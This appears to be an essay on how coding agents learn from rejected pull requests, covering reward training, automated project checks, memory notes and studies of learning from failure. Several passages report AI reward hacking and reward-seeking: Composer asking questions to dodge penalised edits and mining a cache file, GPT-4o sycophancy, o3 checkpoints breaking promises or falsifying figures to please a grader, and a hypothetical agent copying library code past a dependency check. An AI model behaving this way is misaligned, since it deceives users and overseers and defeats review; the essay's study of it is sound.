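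As with Tab, an attempt that is likely to fail has a negative expected reward, so an option worth zero is better. Cursor deliberately gave Tab a reward of zero for showing no suggestion, since a programmer loses little without one, but Composer's users had asked for work to be done.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid penalties by not writing code. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking was never a worse choice than editing. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share of responses with edits, which would otherwise have fallen steeply. The penalties had unintentionally taught Composer to propose less, the same lesson as in the billing example.

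Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because every part of the system that collects and scores data can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object if it isn't done. Each attempt to cheat therefore helps developers find a flaw in the system.

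Their argument holds if the reward captures what users want, and in both cases it didn't. Cursor says it discovered the decline in edits through its own monitoring, not through user complaints. Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulations. Composer 2.5 trained partly on artificial tasks that required it to rebuild a feature deleted from a project. In one of them, it recovered part of the deleted code by working out the format of a leftover cache file. Cursor discovered this using agentic monitoring tools. Real users are a useful extra check, but only for failures they can see and dislike.

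### When users reward agreement

Users' approval can be the problem. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI published an account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May 2025.

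OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, the model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

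The episode both supports and undermines Cursor's argument. Public complaints exposed the problem quickly, but users' ratings had helped cause it, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new model. People objected once they saw the overall pattern, which a rating of a single answer doesn't capture.

Code review has a similar weakness. A maintainer with a long queue may be quicker to merge a change that looks tidy and comes with a confident description. An agent trained on those decisions could become better at presentation without writing better code. Whether an edit remains in the project, which Cursor measures, is probably a safer signal than a click of approval, since bugs have more time to appear.

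### Models that follow the grader

Sycophancy and broken tool calls leave visible traces, but a model that behaves well only because it expects a reward is harder to detect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intentions, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

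The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If $f$ is a behaviour, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the measure is

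$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model does $f$ after reading that the named authorities prefer $f$ or its opposite. A positive result means that the model tends to follow the grader. Setting the authorities against each other is necessary because a model that reads only about the grader's preference may assume that users share it. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in most tests, though it was less reliable for the model that pleased users.

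They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership held opposite views on whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader preferred a finished task | Broke the promise when the grader preferred honesty |
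|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar change appeared in a test of whether the model would falsify figures in a report, and in harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests of these harmless choices, the late checkpoint followed the grader more on average than the early one did. Beliefs about users, leadership and the law had much less influence on these choices, so the change was specific to the grader.

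These checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so they are not evidence of how the released o3 behaved. The effect rose clearly in short Python problems but less consistently in a test based on ordinary programming exercises, which is closer to a coding agent's daily work. o3's rewards in this run came from automated graders, not from maintainers who closed its pull requests.

The same problem could arise with human reviewers. Suppose a company trains an agent on the decisions of maintainers who reject any new entry in the billing module's dependency list. The agent might learn to keep outside code out of the module, or it might learn what the maintainers look at. In the second case, it could copy a library's source code into the module, where the dependency list wouldn't show it. The maintainers would merge the change, and the auditors would never examine it. Training on more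 decisions by the same maintainers wouldn't correct this, because both kinds of agent would get the same rewards.

Correcting individual tricks may also matter for this reason. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on its tasks. On one coding-style choice, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15 for a second model, Kimi K2.5. If Cursor had left the broken tool calls unpunished, Composer might have learned more than that one trick from them.

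### Why reward-seeking might spread during training

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this effect. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect didn't appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may differ from o3 in many ways, so the result doesn't refute the original finding. But it suggests that the effect depends on how a company trains its model.

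One candidate is the variety of the training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what the grader rewards.

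As a simplified example, suppose a model gets 10,000 practice runs spread across ten kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind has about 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If the runs cover 1,000 kinds of task instead, each such habit has only about ten chances. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000 runs either way, so its advantage over specialised habits is a hundred times greater in the second case. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, using a toy model, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

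This result is awkward for the training view. The main advantage of training is that a company can pool weak signals from a huge number of users, but those users' preferences differ and often conflict. For example, one maintainer rejects outside packages while another rejects hand-written replacements for them. Few specific habits would earn rewards across thousands of projects, but guessing what the person in charge will approve would nearly always earn them. This is desirable up to a point, because a good agent should adapt to each project. It becomes harmful when the agent adapts to what a reviewer will notice instead of what the project needs. Nobody has yet tested whether training on real rejections has this effect.

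A company could test whether its model is becoming more sensitive to its reviewers' approval than to the purpose of its work. It would apply Højmark and colleagues' method to the model, using documents in which reviewers and the company's leadership want different things. The full set of comparisons on coding style required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint, so it wouldn't fit into a five-hour release cycle, but the company could run a smaller version every few weeks.

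## The case for changing the project instead of the agent

Training spreads a lesson to every project that uses the model, including projects where the lesson is wrong. Supporters of the fourth view would leave the agent unchanged. They would build the few rejections that matter into the project itself, and agents would carry nothing forward from the rest.

Maintainers can build a lesson into a project in several ways. A test runs the program and fails if the program misbehaves. A lint rule scans the code without running it and reports forbidden patterns. A pull request template lists questions for contributors to answer in the description, and a contribution policy sets out what the maintainers will accept. Tests and lint rules are the strongest part of the case because they apply automatically to every contributor. A check on billing's packages would stop a new employee, an outside volunteer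 and an agent in the same way, whether or not they knew about the earlier closure. It would also keep working if the company switched to a different agent.

Changing the project can also prevent rejections that have little to do with code quality. For example, a check for other open pull requests on the same issue could catch some duplicates before a maintainer reads them.

### From a repeated remark to a check

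Suppose the billing maintainer has explained that auditors examine every outside package billing uses, and has since had to repeat this on two more pull requests. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, describe a way of turning a project's written policies into checks. With a few additions, it would also work for a review remark:

1. Reduce the remark to a single requirement with a condition and a required behaviour. Here, if a change affects billing, then billing must use only approved packages.
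2. Confirm that a program can test it. The evidence has to appear in something the program can inspect, such as the code change or the commit message, and the answer can't be a matter of opinion.
3. Write the check, probably with a language model. Dang and colleagues' checks averaged 43 lines of code.
4. Try it on at least three cases: a change that complies, a change that doesn't, and a change to which the rule doesn't apply.
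5. Have a person compare the check with the original remark.
6. Run it on the existing code and decide what to do about old violations.
7. Write a failure message that gives the reason, and make the check compulsory.

Dang and colleagues extracted 1,759 requirements from the documentation of 12 open-source projects and turned 823 of them (47%) into checks. Two experienced programmers reviewed 150 checks that had passed their automatic tests and accepted 87.2%. About one in eight was faulty or doubtful, which is a good reason not to skip the fifth step.

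In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write checks from a short description. A lint check for Android apps has to scan the right kind of file, call the lint tool's functions correctly, register itself with the tool and decide when to report a problem. Four models each had up to five attempts at 113 real checks, with error messages and extracts from the tool's documentation. They produced working versions of 57% to 85% of the checks, depending on the model.

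Across all the set-ups with repeated attempts, 87% of the checks that ran but failed their tests had missed a problem they should have reported. This kind of error is easy to overlook because the check passes, whereas a false alarm annoys someone straight away. The team should therefore test each check against several different violations and keep some of them hidden from the model that writes it. Fakorede and colleagues warn that a model that can see the tests may write code that handles only those cases.

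### A dependency allowlist for billing

For the billing project, the check could be an allowlist, a file that names the packages the auditors have already examined. Whenever someone opens or updates a pull request, the project's automated build compares the packages that billing uses with the list. If it finds one that isn't there, the build fails with this message:

> The date library is not on billing's approved list. Auditors examine every outside package that billing uses. Use the built-in date functions instead. If they can't do the job, ask the billing maintainer before writing more code.

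An agent can read this message while it is still working and switch to the built-in functions without involving a reviewer. A hook could deliver the message even earlier. *YUL* (2026) explains that when a hook blocks a command, the model receives the hook's message in place of the command's result and can try again. A hook on the command that installs packages would stop the agent before it wrote any code that used the library. But hooks work only where someone has set them up, so the project would still need the build check for everyone else.

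The team could test the allowlist on four changes.

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Billing fixes the due date with built-in functions | Pass |
| Billing adds the date library | Fail, with the message |
| Reporting adds the date library | The check does not apply |
| Billing starts using the date library after reporting has added it | Fail, with the message |

The fourth case is the easiest to get wrong. If the whole project shares one list of dependencies, the library is already on it, so a check that looks only for new entries would find nothing. The check has to examine which packages billing's code uses.

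The allowlist also needs protection, because an agent trying to fix a failed build might add the library to it. The project should require the billing maintainer's approval for any change to that file.

### Why a written policy is not enough

A contribution policy takes less work to add than a check, but agents rarely read it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 real issues from projects with rules about AI contributions. When the relevant rule wasn't in a file the agent loaded automatically, agents opened the policy file in only 3.5% of runs.

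Some of the rules required contributors to run checks before submitting their work. Compliance ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the agent, and quoting the rule in the agent's instruction file made little difference. The researchers then sent agents that had broken a rule one message naming it and asking for a correction, which raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. A failed build gives an agent similar feedback, so the result is encouraging for automatic checks, although each agent had only about 25 runs on these rules.

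Feedback was much less effective when the rule required an agent to abandon its work. None of the four agents declined on its own to contribute to a project that banned AI contributions. When a message pointed out the ban and asked the agents to withdraw, the most compliant one did so in 23% of cases. A project that wants to enforce a ban will have to block the submissions itself.

### What OpenAI's team measured

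An OpenAI team has used this approach on a large scale. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex wrote all the code. The team turned review comments and bugs into documentation or tools, and when documentation wasn't enough, it turned the rule into code. Automatic checks enforce rules about dependencies between parts of the application, naming, and file length. Their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem.

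Over five months, a team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. The project grew to around a million lines, and the team estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up after the agents, which tended to copy poor patterns already in the code. They replaced the Friday cleanups with written principles and regular Codex tasks that look for violations and propose corrections. A person can review most of these corrections in under a minute.

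These figures show that a team can work quickly this way, but not how much the checks contributed. Lopopolo doesn't report how often agents repeated a mistake before and after the team added a check for it, and there was no comparison team. The team also didn't require human review, so its results may not apply to projects where maintainers close many proposals.

In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing AI can maintain code, and that OpenAI's account includes little about verifying that the product behaves correctly. Böckeler also doubts that adding such checks to an older project would always be worthwhile, because they might produce too many warnings about existing code. The billing project could limit this problem by asking the auditors to approve the packages it already uses before it switches on the allowlist.

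### Letting most rejections lapse

A team can't turn a rejection into a check without knowing the reason, and between a third and 70% of rejections come without one. Even when the reason is clear, the lesson may not matter again. At GA technologies, Asada and colleagues found that only 94 of 464 rules (20.3%) led to a review comment followed by a recorded code change within 65 days. This may understate the rules' value, since some may never have had a chance to apply.

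It is hard to predict which lessons will be useful. Asada and colleagues ranked rules by features known from the start, such as their length and whether they included an example. Keeping the top half would have preserved 53.8% of the rules that later produced a comment for the developer, compared with 49.2% for a random half. The difference could easily be due to chance.

*Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar decision about whether to store anything from a session at all. The study simulated long histories of conversations between 20 artificial users and an assistant whose memory held 200 entries. Some conversations belonged to long projects, while others were one-off requests. When the system could distinguish the two and stored information only from the long projects, it retained more useful information and answered more questions correctly than when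 it stored everything.

However, the benefit mostly disappeared when a language model had to make the choice. Two of the three methods did worse than storing everything. The third, which grouped related sessions into projects, did only slightly better, and it often kept treating a topic as important after the user's needs had changed. The experiment used chat sessions and fairly small models, so coding agents might do better. Still, it suggests that letting an agent decide what to forget could be worse than having no filter.

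A project can avoid some of this guesswork by waiting for a remark to recur. Let $n$ be the number of future proposals that would break the rule, $d$ the share of them that the check would catch, $r$ the time saved by each catch, and $C$ the time spent writing the check, maintaining it and dealing with false alarms. The check saves time if

$$n\,d\,r > C$$

Suppose the check takes three hours of work in total, catches 80% of violations, and saves a reviewer 15 minutes per catch. It then saves time only if more than 15 proposals would have broken the rule. A preference about variable names might never be violated that often. But if each unapproved package in billing would cause a day of extra audit work, one violation would be enough to justify the check. A team therefore shouldn't have to wait for a second rejection before adding a check for a serious violation.

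### How much carried-over notes help

Letting lessons lapse does less harm if agents gain little from notes anyway. The evaluations of AGENTS.md files found higher costs and no clear rise in success, and some tests of memory are similarly discouraging. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested existing memory systems on 111 coding tasks from real projects, and 11 of its 12 combinations of model and memory system did no better than the same model without memory. The results also suggest that the projects' histories contained useful experience that the systems failed to deliver.

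In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tested a simpler kind of reminder. When an agent's context fills up, the software running it cuts or condenses earlier text, so the agent can lose track of what it found. Renor ran a small Gemma 4 model on 98 tasks with and without an automatic reminder of its latest finding. The model solved 47 tasks with the reminder and 48 without. With the reminder, it solved more of the first 48 tasks (29 compared with 25) and fewer of the next 50 (18 compared with 23), but neither difference was statistically significant.

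The effect is hard to measure partly because agents' results vary so much. When Renor ran 48 of the tasks twice without the reminder, the outcome changed for nine of them. The full test therefore can't rule out a gain of about six percentage points from the reminder, or a loss of about eight. It also covered only one small model and memory within a single task, so it doesn't show whether a lesson from a rejection would help a month later. GitHub's randomised trial is more relevant to that question and suggests that memory does help, since developers merged more of the agent's work when it had memory.

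Notes can also change where an agent looks. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of five related tasks, with a new session for each task. In one experiment, some agents received interface notes listing the functions they had written earlier and explaining how to use them.

| Measure | No notes | Interface notes |
|---|---|---|
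| Files opened per task | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| Relevant functions from the original project that the agent reused | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| Relevant functions from its own earlier work that the agent reused | 30.0% | 67.8% |
| Tasks that passed every test | 30.4% | 30.4% |

The agents with notes searched less and missed more of the project's existing code, but they made much better use of the code they wrote themselves and duplicated less code overall. The notes helped on balance, although they drew attention away from anything they didn't mention. A note about the rejected date library could likewise lead an agent to write its own date function without checking whether the project already had one.

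Ma and colleagues ran this experiment with one model and one agent program on five Python libraries. The notes also encouraged agents to reuse the listed functions, so the list alone may not explain the improvement. Because the notes described working code, the results may not apply to notes about rejected proposals.

### What checks leave out

The most serious objection is that many of a reviewer's reasons can't become a check. Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 instructions from agents' instruction files and judged that 44.0% were explicit, practical and visible in the resulting files or commits. They could write compliance tests for 62.9% of those, or about 28% of the original instructions. Some of the others would be easy to enforce in a different way. For example, the finished code doesn't show whether an agent ran the linter (the program that applies lint rules) as instructed, but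 the project can run it automatically.

Taste, priorities and design intent are harder to enforce with checks. OpenAI's limits on file length enforce one small part of good taste, but they can't determine whether a design is clear. In the billing example, a check could enforce a ban on one library, on outside packages in billing or on all new dependencies. If the real reason for the rejection was that another team was rewriting billing, the project could temporarily block changes to the module. But someone would still have to decide whether an urgent invoice fix justified an exception.

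People may also mistake a passed check for approval. The agents that Dang and colleagues tested resolved over 80% of their issues on average but violated 43.1% of the applicable project policies. In one case, an agent's change to Django, a web framework, passed every test but used a form of test that Django's guidelines forbid. Adding a check for each such policy would help, but a change could still pass with problems the checks don't cover. For instance, the allowlist would pass a billing change that copied in the library's source code. A maintainer who saw that all the checks had passed might read it less carefully than before.

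Finally, letting lessons lapse means reviewers will have to repeat themselves, at least until a remark has come up often enough to justify a check. Someone also has to notice the repetition. If three maintainers each reject one outside package in billing, they may not realise that it has happened three times. Deleting notes after 28 days without use could also hide the pattern. The project should therefore keep the reasons for closures in a searchable record for its maintainers, even if agents never load it, and regularly review that record for recurring remarks.

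## Whether lessons from failure help on new tasks

Storing cases, writing rules and training on rejections all depend on the assumption that lessons from one failure will help an agent with later work. The evidence for this is mixed. When Ouyang and colleagues added lessons from failures to lessons from successes, their agent completed slightly more shopping tasks. But *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that learned only from failures could then complete some of the tasks they had failed, but rarely improved on new ones. Agents seem to learn more from failures when they can also see something that worked. If so, a project should store a rejected proposal together with the version that people later accepted.

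### Learning from failures alone

Zhao and colleagues deliberately made their test hard. For each model, they chose tasks it had failed three times in a row, then had an agent with no stored experience attempt them one by one. After each failure, the agent reflected on the log of its run and updated its lessons. When it occasionally succeeded, it moved on without updating them. Nobody told it whether it had succeeded or showed it a score or a correct answer.

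The researchers kept the models' weights fixed and tested three systems for storing lessons. ReasoningBank, which Ouyang and colleagues built, writes short memory items. SkillOpt edits a document of instructions and keeps an edit only if it improves results on separate validation tasks. Evo-Harness sorts lessons into general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task. The researchers tested ten models, though not in every combination, on tasks from four environments: household chores in a text-based simulation, customer service with a simulated customer, working websites, and an online shop called WebShop.

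The study used two measures:

- Source-task recovery is the share of failed tasks that the agent completes when it retries them once, straight after learning from them.
- Held-out success is the share it completes from a fixed set of tasks that played no part in producing the lessons.

For the billing agent, recovery would mean fixing the due dates in a way the maintainer accepts. Held-out success would mean doing better on other work, such as the timestamps in the reporting module.

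Agents recovered some of their failed tasks, but their held-out results mostly stayed level or fell. These are some of the results from the websites and the online shop:

| Model and system | Held-out tasks | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | Discussion forum | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | Discussion forum | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | Shop administration | 47.8% | 47.8% |
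| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | WebShop | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | WebShop | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | WebShop | 21.6% | 32.2% |

The WebShop figures are average scores, because a purchase can be partly right. The forum had only 27 held-out tasks, so the drop in the first row is from seven completed tasks to two. The last row is a clear exception to the pattern.

Recovery was also low, between 3.5% and 15.4% on the websites, and some of it may have been luck. An agent with a 10% chance of completing a task will fail four times in a row about 66% of the time, and still has a 10% chance on the next attempt.

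A longer run, in which three models each attempted 800 household tasks, gave similar results. With Evo-Harness, Qwen3.5-27B got worse on held-out tasks as it accumulated lessons, and with SkillOpt, Qwen3.5-4B levelled off. Both still solved some of the tasks they had previously failed.

### How agents misread their failures

To find out what went wrong, three annotators compared the agents' lessons with the logs they were based on. They found four kinds of error, and one update could contain several.

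| Error | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | An agent searches ten drawers before finding a statue on a shelf, runs out of steps, and records exhaustive searching as a successful strategy | 28–44% | 20–32% |
| Misattribution | An agent opens a similarly named product category and takes the page's filters as proof that it is the right one | 31–53% | 25–39% |
| Lost conditions | "Go back before starting a new search" becomes "always go back from a results page" | 24–35% | 20–26% |
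| Harmful guidance | After three failed explanations, stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer to a person | 33–43% | 23–27% |

Each percentage is the share of updates with that error, and it varies with the environment and the system for storing lessons. GPT-5.6 Sol used only Evo-Harness. When both models used it, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower error rate in 10 of 12 comparisons, so stronger models probably misread their failures less often. But even GPT-5.6 Sol got the cause of the failure wrong in at least a quarter of its updates.

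The customer-service lesson shows how one of these errors can spread. A customer asked a later agent for step-by-step instructions to turn on data roaming. The agent decided to give them, but then recalled the lesson and transferred the customer, leaving six required actions undone. Another agent sent a customer looking for menu options that didn't exist, then used the customer's confusion as its reason to give up.

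### When correct lessons don't transfer

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test in five set-ups, keeping only lessons that people had checked and found correct. Recovery rose modestly in all five, but in four of them the final held-out results were no better than those of an agent with no lessons.

The correct lessons were often too specific to the steps and conditions of the original task. In the billing project, a note on calculating the last day of a month could be accurate and still be useless to an agent parsing timestamps. Having a person approve each lesson would therefore keep out false ones but wouldn't make the rest useful for other work.

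### What helped more than failures

The researchers then relaxed the rules for Qwen3.5-27B in four ways. One version of the agent learned only from successes, on tasks the model had completed in all three attempts. Another learned from both successes and failures on randomly chosen tasks. A third learned from failures but saw the official verdict on each. The fourth could take ten extra turns to investigate a failure before writing its lesson.

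All four changes generally improved held-out results compared with learning from failures alone. Successes helped most, giving the best final results on all four websites and, with SkillOpt, on WebShop. Mixing successes and failures usually helped less. Verdicts and extra investigation brought limited gains, and allowing 20 turns of investigation instead of five made only a modest difference.

The comparison is somewhat biased against failures, because each version of the agent worked on different tasks. The successes came from tasks the model could reliably do, while the failures came from tasks it had never managed, and those tasks may have been less similar to the held-out set. But this probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results. The randomly chosen tasks should have been the most similar to the held-out tasks, and agents that learned from them still did worse than agents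 that learned only from successes.

### Why other studies found that failures help

ReasoningBank's earlier results are compatible with this. Ouyang and colleagues never tested their system using failures alone, so their gain shows only that adding failures to a store of successes can help.

Two other studies are harder to reconcile, because agents in both learned more from failures alone than from successes alone. Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, tested agents in a simulated phone environment. The held-out tasks used the same apps as the training tasks but different contacts, files and calendars.

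| Source of lessons | Finding information | Carrying out actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 43.1% | 48.3% |
| Successes only | 47.6% | 52.1% | 49.9% |
| Failures only | 67.9% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| Both | 60.7% | 51.4% | 56.1% |

Allard and colleagues suggest that failures help an agent rule out poor ways of searching, while successes supply sequences of actions that work. But there were only 28 information tasks, so the large gain in the first column amounts to about four tasks.

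*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found the same order in two text-based games, one about crafting objects and one about science experiments. Using both kinds of lesson worked best. With failure lessons alone, agents also failed more than 9% of the tasks they could usually do without memory. Some of these failures were due to chance, since agents with no memory failed 9.7% of such tasks on a rerun, averaged over the study's eight test sets. Giving agents a link from each lesson to the original run reduced this failure rate to 7.1% in the crafting game and 8.9% in the science game. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a method that works. The agent with links checked the record of a successful run and used the method anyway.

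In both studies, the system that wrote the lessons knew which runs had failed. That knowledge helped only a little in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, so it can't fully explain the difference. Task difficulty may matter more. Allard's and Lee's teams used failures from single attempts at ordinary tasks, and a failed attempt at a manageable task may contain one mistake among many sensible steps. An agent that has failed the same task three times may not be close enough to a solution to learn much. None of these studies varied difficulty on its own, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

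Failures also seem more useful when the agent has recovered from them. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, found that when an agent loaded the same set of lessons for every task, removing the lessons about failures raised its average WebShop score on new tasks from 0.335 to 0.391. Their own system, Sentry, saves a lesson only after the agent has got past the problem, and shows it only when a similar problem occurs. It scored 0.495, but it also corrects invalid commands and gives general advice, so the saved lessons explain only part of the gain. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) uses repaired failures to train small additions to a model's weights, and reports that these additions helped on harder, unseen tasks.

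Small failures within a longer run can be useful in the same way, because the agent often sees an error message and then finds something that works. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested lessons from such moments on 720 tasks that required several software tools. Answers were correct 68.1% of the time without memory, 71.0% with lessons from failures, 72.2% with lessons from successes and 73.2% with both. The differences between the three kinds of memory could be due to chance, but lessons from failures helped agents find more of the tools they needed, while lessons from successes helped them finish in fewer turns.

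### Whether agents use the lessons they store

A lesson can also fail to help because the agent ignores it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (January 2026) by altering agents' stored experience and measuring whether their results changed. Some of this experience was full logs of earlier runs, and some was condensed into short lessons.

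On most tasks, agents' results fell sharply when the researchers emptied the logs or substituted irrelevant ones. But corrupting the condensed lessons, or replacing them with meaningless symbols, usually made little difference. The tasks where the logs mattered less were mainly knowledge questions, which the models could often answer without logs or lessons.

The result for ReasoningBank is particularly awkward because it stores only condensed lessons. Removing them reduced success on all four kinds of website task, but replacing them with meaningless symbols had almost no effect. Some of the benefit of memory may therefore come from having extra text in the prompt, whatever it contains. An experiment that compares agents with and without notes can't detect this unless it adds a third group with scrambled notes.

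The researchers suggest several causes. Many condensed lessons are too vague to guide a decision, and models give more weight to recent events in the current task than to lessons. Lessons can also distract. Qwen3-32B failed some website tasks that it could complete without lessons. In 62–79% of these failures, depending on the website, the reason was that it had drifted towards whatever the lesson was about.

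The customer-service transfers show that agents do use some lessons. Lee and colleagues examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had completed three times without memory. They traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. So agents seem to use condensed lessons unreliably, sometimes following a bad one and sometimes overlooking a good one. This is another reason to keep the original case attached to any summary of a rejection.

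### From failed tasks to rejected proposals

None of these studies used finished work that a person had rejected, so applying their results to code review requires some judgement.

A silent rejection is probably closest to the version of Zhao and colleagues' experiment that showed agents the verdict, because the agent knows the outcome but has to guess the cause. Knowing the outcome would make it less likely to record the attempt as a success, but it might misidentify the cause even more often than the agents in the experiment did. They could at least look for their mistake in a full log, whereas a maintainer's reason may not appear anywhere. Silent rejections would be the usual case if most projects resemble those in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*.

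A rejection with a stated reason is more promising. If the maintainer explains that auditors examine every outside package in billing, the agent learns something that applies to all later work on the module and that greater skill wouldn't have revealed. A lesson like this should transfer better within the project than advice about searching drawers, but nobody has measured how much better, and the agent would still have to use it.

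### Storing the accepted version too

Even when a maintainer gives no reason for a rejection, the project can often show the agent what it should have done. Suppose the billing maintainer closes the date-library pull request and later merges a fix that uses the built-in date functions. Storing the rejected pull request with the merged fix would give the next agent both an approach to avoid and one that worked.

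The accepted version also helps narrow down why the proposal was rejected. "Avoid changes to billing" is now less likely to be the right lesson, because the maintainer has just merged a billing change. But the two versions, like a preference pair in training, can't show whether the problem was the library's licence, the auditors or a ban on new dependencies.

*Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of this idea. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 24 past changes to a software project without seeing the solutions. After each attempt, it compared its work with the version the project's experts had approved and wrote down lessons from the differences. The researchers then gave it seven later tasks from the same project, with and without these lessons.

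They tried four ways of organising the lessons. In one of the most successful, the overlap between the files the agent changed and those the experts changed rose from 61% to 80%, and the agent's changes went from 159% longer than the experts' on average to 69% longer. In the least successful, the overlap stayed at 71%, and one of the two AI judges preferred the work done with lessons only 26% of the time.

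These results are encouraging, but they cover only seven tasks. The agent's practice attempts never went to a maintainer, so nobody had rejected them. Most importantly, Li and colleagues didn't test an agent that learned from the approved changes alone. Deng and colleagues' system, MemCoder, improved considerably using only accepted changes, so the accepted half of each pair might provide most of the benefit.

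Seeing the right answer may not be enough either. In the customer-service tasks, Zhao and colleagues showed their agents verdicts that sometimes listed the exact actions the agent should have taken, including the address to enter, but the gains on new tasks were still limited.

Nobody appears to have tested pairing rejected proposals with their accepted versions on real review rejections. A project with a long history could do so by giving the same new tasks to agents with different records: none, rejected proposals only, accepted versions only, both together, and mismatched pairs. Maintainers would review the results without knowing which record each agent had. Comparing accepted versions alone with full pairs would show whether the rejected proposals add anything, and the mismatched pairs would show whether agents were using the content at all.

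In the meantime, the billing record could easily include one more field linking to the accepted version, with a note on whether that version was a revision, a different solution or a duplicate that someone else had finished first.

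## How one rejection becomes too broad a rule

An accepted version shows an agent what to do instead, but not where the lesson stops applying. Suppose the billing maintainer has explained that auditors examine every outside package billing uses. Later, an agent that has to parse timestamps in the reporting module loads a note about the rejection and writes its own parser, although nobody would have minded the library there. The agent has overgeneralised by applying a true lesson outside its scope.

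### Errors in writing a lesson and errors in using it

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) defines overgeneralisation by comparing three sets of situations. Let $\pi$ be the agent, $H$ the history a lesson came from, and $m$ the memory the agent carries forward.

- $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ contains the situations in which the lesson is warranted.
- $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ contains the situations that the wording of the memory covers.
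- $\operatorname{sc}_\pi(m)$ contains the situations in which the agent acts on the memory.

A write-time error is a memory that covers more than the history warrants:

$$\operatorname{sc}(m) \setminus \operatorname{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$$

The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". The agent acts wrongly in any situation $x$ in $\operatorname{sc}_\pi(m)$ but not in $\operatorname{sc}(H)$. If the note's wording covers $x$, the agent has followed an overbroad note. If it doesn't, the agent has gone beyond the wording, which is a read-time error. A full transcript of the original conversation adds nothing to the history, so any overgeneralisation from it is a read-time error.

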